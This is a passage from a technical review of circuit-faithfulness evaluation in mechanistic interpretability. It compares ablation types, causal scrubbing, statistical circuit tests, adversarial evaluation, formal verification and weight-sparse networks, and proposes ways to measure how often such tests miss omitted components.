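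The yardstick also favours resample ablation. When $F$ and $Q$ both use it, they differ only in the prompts and the formula, so they should usually agree. When $F$ uses zero ablation, they also differ in the type of ablation. High misranking rates under zero ablation therefore show that the two ablations often rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is closer to the mechanism. A yardstick based on zero ablation might have made resample ablation look unreliable.

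Even with the same ablation, a KL score and a count of matching answers can disagree for good reason. Suppose there are two possible answers and the intact network always gives one of them a probability of 0.99.

| Circuit | Probability of the network's answer | Agreement | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 on every prompt | 100% | 0.46 |
| B | 0.99 on 90% of prompts, 0.20 on the rest | 90% | 0.15 |

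B does better on the KL score, and A does better on $Q$ by 10 points. B reproduces the network exactly on most prompts, while A is always less confident than the network. Whether B is the worse circuit depends on what we want a circuit to reproduce.

This objection can't explain all the results. Geng and colleagues also tried two other formulas, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, and all three formulas misranked the same pair of edited circuits in 3.8% of language-model comparisons and 3.2% of InterpBench comparisons across all ablations. The best formula also varied with the task. Under zero ablation, the logit difference misranked 79% of edited pairs for the indirect-object task, compared with 20% for KL. For the year task, it misranked 25%, compared with 53% for KL.

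Sometimes $Q$ barely changes when a circuit is damaged. The network for task 111 returns the last element of a list and fills the other positions with zeros. A circuit that always outputs zero would be right on at least eight of the nine positions checked, or 89%. Circuits with three quarters of their connections replaced still averaged 90%. This task has the highest misranking rate against a known circuit, 77% under zero ablation, but the average loss is only 5 points.

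For most other InterpBench tasks, $Q$ is a better guide. In task 93, average agreement falls from 99.9% for the known circuit to 93% after one replacement, 46% after replacing a fifth of the circuit and 11% after replacing three quarters. Losing 50 points in such a network is good evidence that the mechanism is damaged, although losing half a point isn't.

### Why these known circuits score higher

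The known circuits in Geng and colleagues' study match their networks on 97% to 100% of answers, whereas those in Gupta and colleagues' 16 main networks kept between none and all of their accuracy. Part of the difference is that Geng and colleagues used only classification tasks, which excludes the numerical tasks that did worst. But the 14 classification networks among the 16 still ranged from 63% to 100% under mean ablation.

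The networks were also trained differently. All ten come from the later InterpBench models, whose training swapped random groups of outside components together. This is close to what $Q$ measures, so high agreement partly results directly from training, but the two tests are not the same. In the network that reverses a list, swapping random groups left 99.996% of answers correct, while replacing the whole residue left 97.78% unchanged, though the inputs were different.

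The type of ablation also differs, since $Q$ uses resample ablation and the earlier accuracies come from mean and zero ablation. To separate the effect of ablation type from that of training, researchers would need to resample-ablate the whole residue in the 16 older networks and measure accuracy under mean and zero ablation in the ten newer ones.

Under mean ablation, only one of 1,769 edited circuits scored higher than a known circuit despite being at least 5 points worse. This would be surprising if the known circuits in the newer networks broke down as badly as many of the older ones, so the later training probably helped. Under zero ablation, seriously damaged circuits often scored higher than known ones, and some of the score differences were very large. The later training apparently did not make the known circuits robust to zero ablation, which is unsurprising because it never used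 zero ablation.

### Restoring signals from the residue

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion, their term for the replaced inputs that the kept components receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs found by the pruning methods, half from each group of tasks. Some pairs included the reference circuit. The better circuit led by at least 0.5 points in every pair and by 3.4 points on average. The score misranked each pair on both the validation and the test prompts.

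They then restored some of the residue's original signals. They grouped the excluded connections by receiving component, chose some groups at random, and let those connections carry their values from the intact network. They restored the same groups in both circuits, wherever each circuit had excluded them. A repair succeeded if the better circuit then scored higher on both the validation prompts and the test prompts, with the same connections restored for both.

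This worked in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had come from resample ablation. At each of five levels, the researchers tried ten selections:

| Share of groups restored | Cases repaired | Median connections restored |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 283 |
| 40% | 87 | 128 |
| 20% | 82 | 83.5 |
| 10% | 66 | 31 |
| 5% | 60 | 17 |

The repairs at the lowest level are the most informative. In half of those 60 cases, restoring 17 or fewer connections changed which circuit scored higher. The order had therefore depended on a small part of the residue, and a researcher could next test whether the sources of those signals belong in the circuit. Repairs at the 80% level are less surprising, because small differences can decide the order when most of the excluded signals are restored. Restoring all of them would make both circuits reproduce the network exactly and tie.

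The figure of 96 is also hard to interpret because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of producing a confirmed reversal, about 95% of cases would succeed. The attempts were not independent, and the check on new prompts rules out reversals that fit only the validation set. But the check doesn't show that restoring signals specifically favours the better circuit. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same procedure to 100 correctly ranked pairs. If it reversed those just as often, it would only be changing the order of circuits with similar scores.

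The experiment shows that the ranking in these cases depends on what the residue supplies, which is evidence that context distortion is one cause of misranking. Geng and colleagues do not propose replacing faithfulness with the restored score, because the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not compute by itself.

### Ablation scores and actual deletion

Some researchers want to remove the pruned components permanently, so that the network is smaller or takes less compute to run. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that can both score a circuit and use it to prune a language model. One of its faithfulness scores uses resample ablation, but its pruning function sets the lowest-ranked attention heads and MLP components to zero. An export step then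 deletes them from the model.

A high score of the first kind is poor evidence about the second operation. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components: A outputs $3x$, B outputs 2 and D outputs $0.1x$, where $x$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Components kept | Component removed | Largest error with a value from another input | Largest error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | B | 0 | 2 |
| A, B | D | 0.3 | 0.4 |

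Deleting everything outside the circuit with the perfect score does five times as much damage. Across a set of circuits like these, higher faithfulness would go with worse performance after pruning, even though both measurements are sound.

CircuitKIT offers zero ablation, which brings the faithfulness score closer to measuring real deletion. But a faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks one behaviour, while the pruning function removes only the lowest-ranked components, and the library then evaluates the smaller model on standard benchmarks. A component that is irrelevant to choosing between "Mary" and "John" may be essential for those benchmarks. A circuit that fails on its own may still help identify components that are safe to delete while most of the network stays in place. Anyone who plans to delete components should therefore test the smaller network on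 the tasks it will have to perform.

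## Tests that examine the removed components directly

A faithfulness test ablates all $n$ pruned components together, which is only one of the $2^n$ ways to turn them on or off (1,048,576 for $n = 20$). Testing other combinations can reveal problems that this one misses. For example, turning off only one of the cancelling components P and N has a large effect.

### Ablating random parts of the residue

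The simplest extension is to leave the circuit running, ablate a random part of the residue and compare the output with the intact network's. Suppose that in each random draw, a researcher ablates each residue component independently with probability $q$. A draw ablates exactly one member of a cancelling pair with probability $2q(1-q)$. If any one of $k$ residue components can perform a function on its own, the network loses that function only when the draw ablates all $k$, which has probability $q^k$. If a single draw reveals a problem with probability $p$, then $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$.

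With $q = 1/2$, half of all draws split the pair, so the probability that none of ten draws splits it is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. A function shared by five interchangeable components disappears in 1 draw in 32, so the probability that it disappears in at least one of ten draws is $1-(31/32)^{10}$, or about 27%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 95 draws, or more than 3,000 if ten components are interchangeable.

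| Chance of ablating each component | Ten draws find a cancelling pair | Ten draws find a function shared by five components |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 27% |
| 90% | 86% | 99.99% |
| 100% (faithfulness test) | 0% | 100% |

Random subsets therefore add to the ordinary test but can't replace it. Drawing some subsets with $q = 1/2$ and others with $q = 0.9$ would address both problems.

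The calculation assumes that all five interchangeable components are in the residue. If the circuit contains one of them, that one still performs their shared function, and no ablation of the residue will reveal the other four. To reveal them, the researcher must also switch off the one in the circuit, as the completeness test does. With $q = 1/2$, at least one of the other four then remains on in 15 of 16 draws, so the network keeps working, although the circuit alone would fail without that component.

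In practice, the test relies on three further assumptions. First, the ablation has to remove what the component contributes, and mean and resample ablation do not do this when the contribution is constant. Second, the researcher has to examine the deviation in each draw separately. Removing only P lowers the logit difference by 3 and removing only N raises it by 3, so the deviations average to zero over many draws. Third, the effect has to be large enough to detect while much of the residue is off. Suppose 200 other components each add or subtract 0.1. Ablating a random half of them shifts the logit difference by about 0.7 in a typical draw. An effect of 3 would stand out against this, but detecting an effect of 0.5 would require making many draws and comparing those with the component on to those with it off.

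A large deviation also does not prove that the network normally uses those components, because a half-ablated network may be in a state that no input produces. The later InterpBench networks should largely avoid this problem, since their training included random draws of this kind.

### Causal scrubbing

Tests on random subsets examine only the components the researcher left out. The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests whether the kept components compute what they are supposed to.

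Consider a model that completes Python code and has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The proposed explanation is that an early neuron records the type of mark and a later attention head copies this information to the end of the string. A researcher would scrub the model as follows:

1. Replace the neuron's output with its output on another program whose string opens with the same type of mark.
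2. Replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from random programs, whatever marks they contain.
3. Check whether the average loss stays the same.

The replacement in step 1 should be harmless if the neuron records only the type of mark. Step 2 is a form of resample ablation, but it draws values from the whole dataset instead of a matched prompt, so these values do not preserve the information that matched prompts share.

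*Some notes on a very cool looking paper! Causal Scrubbing (CS)*, a reader's summary, gives pseudocode for the general case. The procedure works backwards from the output. At each node, every relevant input gets a new prompt that agrees with the old one on the claimed feature, and all irrelevant inputs take their values from one random prompt. The procedure then repeats this for the nodes that feed into each relevant input.

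The main drawback is that the researcher needs a claim about what each kept component computes, and pruning algorithms don't provide one. The number of prompts can also grow quickly. With three relevant inputs at each of four levels, a single scrubbed run needs up to $3^4 = 81$ prompts at the lowest level.

The removed components can still matter in several ways even when a circuit passes the test. Errors can cancel across prompts. Two irrelevant inputs to the same node take their values from the same random prompt, so if they cancel on every prompt, they still cancel after resampling. Resampling also leaves constant values unchanged. Inactive backup components stay inactive because the relevant components keep working, using values from equivalent prompts.

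### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests that need no account of what each component computes. Three of them are strict:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. In their experiments, a share between 40% and 60% counts as equivalent.
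- *Independence.* After the researcher ablates the circuit, how well the remaining network does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full network does on it.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should change its performance more than removing a connection that the researcher had added at random.

They applied these tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers.

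| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test most directly examines the residue, which is what remains of the network after the circuit is removed. For the documentation, indirect-object and later-year circuits, the residue's performance still varied with the full network's, which is evidence that information relevant to the task remained outside the circuit. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the residue is unimportant, because a residue that does one necessary step but can't complete the task alone may perform equally badly on every prompt.

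Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Suppose a circuit beats the full network on 65% of prompts, just outside the permitted range. A simple binomial test at the 5% level would detect this about 23% of the time with 100 prompts and 95% with 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference. The results on compiled circuits show that correct circuits can pass, but they do not establish whether defective ones would fail.

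The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the full model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 5 points too high on half the prompts and 5 points too low on the rest would pass perfectly. For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues assume that the connections they add at random are unnecessary, but these connections come from the residue, and whether the residue is important is still an open question.

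In a more informative follow-up to the minimality test, they removed connections from the published circuits one after another, starting with those that seemed to matter least. They could remove about half of the later-year circuit and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit with little change in faithfulness. Either these connections do nothing for the task or the score cannot detect their loss. In a network without a known circuit, the score alone can't show which is true.

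Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, so their scores are unlikely to be due to chance. But a random circuit probably lacks many necessary components, so a circuit could be more faithful than a random one and still lack some of them.

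In these comparisons, ablating the indirect-object or later-year circuit with replacement values from matched prompts did more damage than ablating the whole model, but this did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that necessity checks, which measure the damage from removing a circuit, are not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

### Searching for the worst input

A circuit can have a good average score and still fail badly on a few prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the cases in which circuits deviate most from their networks. Each case pairs a prompt with a source of replacement values.

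In one of the worst cases for the Python documentation task, the function has arguments including `header`, `response` and `node`. The text has already described `header` and `response`, so `node` should come next. The full network gives `node` a logit of 21.3, well ahead of any other word. The circuit ranks `file` (20.1) and `line` (18.0) above `node` (17.9), although `file` and `line` are arguments of the function in the source prompt, not of this one. In another case, the correct answer is `names` and the circuit's top answer is `image`, again from the source prompt.

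These errors show that values from the ablated components can reach the output and determine the answer, an effect that an average score could hide. But the ablation introduced the wrong names, so the errors do not show that these components help the intact network. Repeating the test on these prompts with mean ablation would help to determine whether the intact network relies on the components or the errors came only from the introduced names.

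The worst cases are more serious for some tasks than for others. In one of the ten worst pairs for the later-year task, for example, the circuit and the full network both rank "95" first and differ only in which years they rank next.

Searching all pairs takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 prompts give almost a million combinations of prompt and source. A small random sample takes less but can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time. Even an exhaustive search covers only the prompts in the pool. It also ablates the entire residue every time, so it would not detect P and N.

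### Random ablation during training

Researchers can use random ablations to find a network's parts instead of using them to test a finished circuit. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in 2025, splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts. For each input, training ablates the supposedly unneeded parts by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the output. A part can count as unneeded only if partly removing it, in many combinations with other parts, barely changes the output.

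This penalises cancelling pairs. If P and N, which contribute 3 and −3, each keep a random share of their output, drawn uniformly between zero and one, they rarely cancel, and the average size of the remainder is 1. Training would therefore tend either to mark both as needed or to merge them into one part with no net effect.

Interchangeable parts are harder to detect, for the same reason as before. With uniform draws, the chance that all five parts in a group keep less than a tenth of their output is 1 in 100,000. A penalty averaged over random draws would almost never include that case, so training also needs runs with all the supposedly unneeded parts turned fully off.

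The method takes far more compute than a faithfulness test because researchers have to train a decomposition for each network. A low penalty is also not independent evidence for the result, since training minimised that penalty. A separate test with new inputs and different ablation patterns would be more convincing.

### Proofs over a range of values

Sampling always leaves some cases untested. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a neural network verifier. This is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. They join the full network and its pruned version into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs.

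They prove two kinds of statement. For *input robustness*, the replacement values stay fixed and the circuit must match the network on every input near the test images. For *patching robustness*, the circuit runs on the test images themselves while the residue takes any set of values that an input in a chosen region could produce:

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \big|f_C(x \mid R = h_R(z)) - f_M(x)\big| \le \delta.$$

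Here $f_M(x)$ is the full network's output on image $x$, and $f_C(x \mid R = h_R(z))$ is the output when the residue $R$ is set to $h_R(z)$, its values on input $z$. $Z$ is the region, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference. For classification, the outputs are the logits of the correct class.

The table shows how often circuits found by ordinary pruning passed the patching-robustness check, and how long it took to find a circuit that was certain to pass.

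| Task of the network | Components | Pass if found with zero ablation | Pass if found with mean ablation | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 57% | 63% | 3 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 31 | 58% | 56% | 12 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 38% | 41% | 48 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 | 46% | 33% | 90 minutes |

Components are individual neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Ordinary pruning takes less than a second on these networks. About half of the circuits it found, and more than half in the larger networks, stayed within the permitted difference with one replacement value but exceeded it with another from the region. The certified circuits were about the same size as those from ordinary pruning, so the guarantee did not generally require keeping more of the network.

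However, certified circuits can be large. For the photographs, the circuits kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters, so the proof covered only the six or so that were removed. When Hadad and colleagues widened the region for input robustness on the digit network from 0.01 to 0.05 around each pixel value, the average certified circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons, and none of the circuits from ordinary pruning passed.

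Each proof also covers only a small set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues look for a separate circuit for each batch of three images from one class, and take the residue's replacement values from slightly altered versions of those images. These values may still contain much of the information needed for the right answer. If the region contains only the test image itself, the replacement values equal the originals and even an empty circuit passes. A proof over a narrow region can therefore hold even when the residue performs most of the computation.

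A circuit can also pass the proof when the pruned components cancel each other out. One network in the paper adds $v_3 = x$ to the difference between two identical components, $v_1 = v_2 = \max(0, x)$. The circuit $\{v_3\}$ passes because $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel whatever input their replacement values come from. Hadad and colleagues use the same network to prove that pruning one component at a time can also leave an unneeded pair in the circuit.

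They also state a condition under which a single proof would cover all $2^n$ patterns of ablation, whereas testing random subsets covers only a sample. The circuit must pass both checks together, the region for the residue must include the region for the inputs, and the residue and circuit must be able to take every combination of their individual values. If all three requirements hold, adding components back to a certified circuit can never break it. The pair $v_1$ and $v_2$ violates the last requirement because the two are always equal, and components that read the same input will usually be correlated in some way.

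The main limit for now is scale. The largest of these networks has 72 components, while GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections. The verifier sometimes ran out of time even on these small networks.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network to have fewer routes through which the residue could affect the circuit. Gao and colleagues did this by forcing most weights to zero throughout training. In their sparsest transformers, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

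The pruning method assigned a trainable number to each neuron, attention channel and similar unit. It kept units whose number was positive and mean-ablated the rest. Training minimised the task error plus a penalty for the number of units kept. Switching a unit on or off has no useful gradient, so training used the gradient of a smooth approximation. The next step was to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

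At any given loss, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could individually check the 32 that the circuit doesn't use. In an ordinary transformer, each part reads from everything before it, so there would be far more connections to check.

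In the necessity check, performance collapsed once Gao and colleagues ablated these small circuits, so the residue cannot do the tasks alone.

Gao and colleagues' use of average values also addresses a problem with resample ablation. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Matched prompts use the same variable name, so resampling between them would leave the name in place, and pruning could discard the components that copy it. Averages over the training data don't preserve the name. In early experiments, they found that resampling from matched prompts gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

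Two details of the procedure make a good score less informative about the removed components. The pruning rewards correct answers rather than similarity to the intact model. After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve calibration, and write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general. If the removed components had supplied half of the margin on every prompt, doubling the remaining logits would restore the full margin and hide the loss.

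One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues simplified by hand omits a component that the intact model uses. The circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, and an attention layer outside it amplifies the signal for depth. They ablated this layer's contribution and scaled up the signal from an earlier layer to compensate. Setting the contribution to zero without compensation raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, so the intact model depends on it. They describe the contribution as harmless redundancy, which is reasonable for an account of how the model counts brackets, but the simplified circuit doesn't include every component that takes part.

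The same circuit also passed a test that involves no ablation. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over all the tokens so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The unpruned model made this mistake. A successful prediction about the intact model is good evidence that the kept components do what the explanation claims, but it provides little evidence about the removed components.

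Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They had difficulty replacing irrelevant units with arbitrary values, and values that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable for only some tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's real computations. Small circuits are easier to understand and check, but their size is not evidence that the pruned parts do nothing.

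### Measuring how often a test misses an omission

Each of these tests needs a measured error rate before a pass can count as strong evidence. Networks with known circuits allow researchers to measure it by making the mistake on purpose:

1. Choose the ablation, the formula and the lowest acceptable score before looking at the test networks.
2. Score every known circuit, along with larger versions that include random residue components. None of these lacks anything the task needs, so a score below the threshold is a false alarm.
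3. Delete one component with a large node effect from the circuit and score it again. A score that stays above the threshold is a missed omission.
4. Delete pairs, random groups, and all the components that perform one step of the algorithm, and record the same result.
5. Report false alarms and missed omissions separately for each type of ablation and each kind of deletion, counting networks with the same circuit only once.

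Deleting components suits this question better than swapping them in and out, because a swapped-in component can cause damage that lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the omission.

Earlier results already provide a few miss and false-alarm rates. For the compiled circuit that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, resample ablation misses one of the four possible single omissions (the connection that carries positions), and zero ablation misses none. Mean ablation with a 90% accuracy threshold gives false alarms for nine of the 16 main InterpBench circuits (56%).

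The number of distinct circuits limits how precise the rates can be. Excluding duplicates and one defective model, InterpBench has at most 35 different circuits from RASP programs. If a test caught one deletion from each of 35 circuits, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the same test accepted only 7 of 16 correct circuits, a pass would be at least 5 times as likely for a correct circuit as for a defective one, which would raise a 50% probability that a circuit is correct to about 84%. New circuits would help more than further deletions from the same circuits, because results from the same circuit are not independent.

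Because InterpBench's training discourages cancelling pairs and backups, researchers would have to add them deliberately. For example, they could add two heads with opposite outputs to a compiled network, or a backup head that takes over when another head is turned off. They could then measure how often each test detects the added structures.

Existing studies have carried out parts of this procedure. The accuracies that Gupta and colleagues report for isolated circuits show how often the test gives a false alarm, but not how often it misses an omission. Geng and colleagues report misranking rates, which do not show how often a damaged circuit passes a fixed threshold. Shi and colleagues showed that two correct circuits pass their tests, but did not delete components from those circuits to see whether the tests would then fail. None of the three studies reports both error rates for deliberate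 omissions at a fixed threshold, and it is unclear whether anyone else has published the full procedure.
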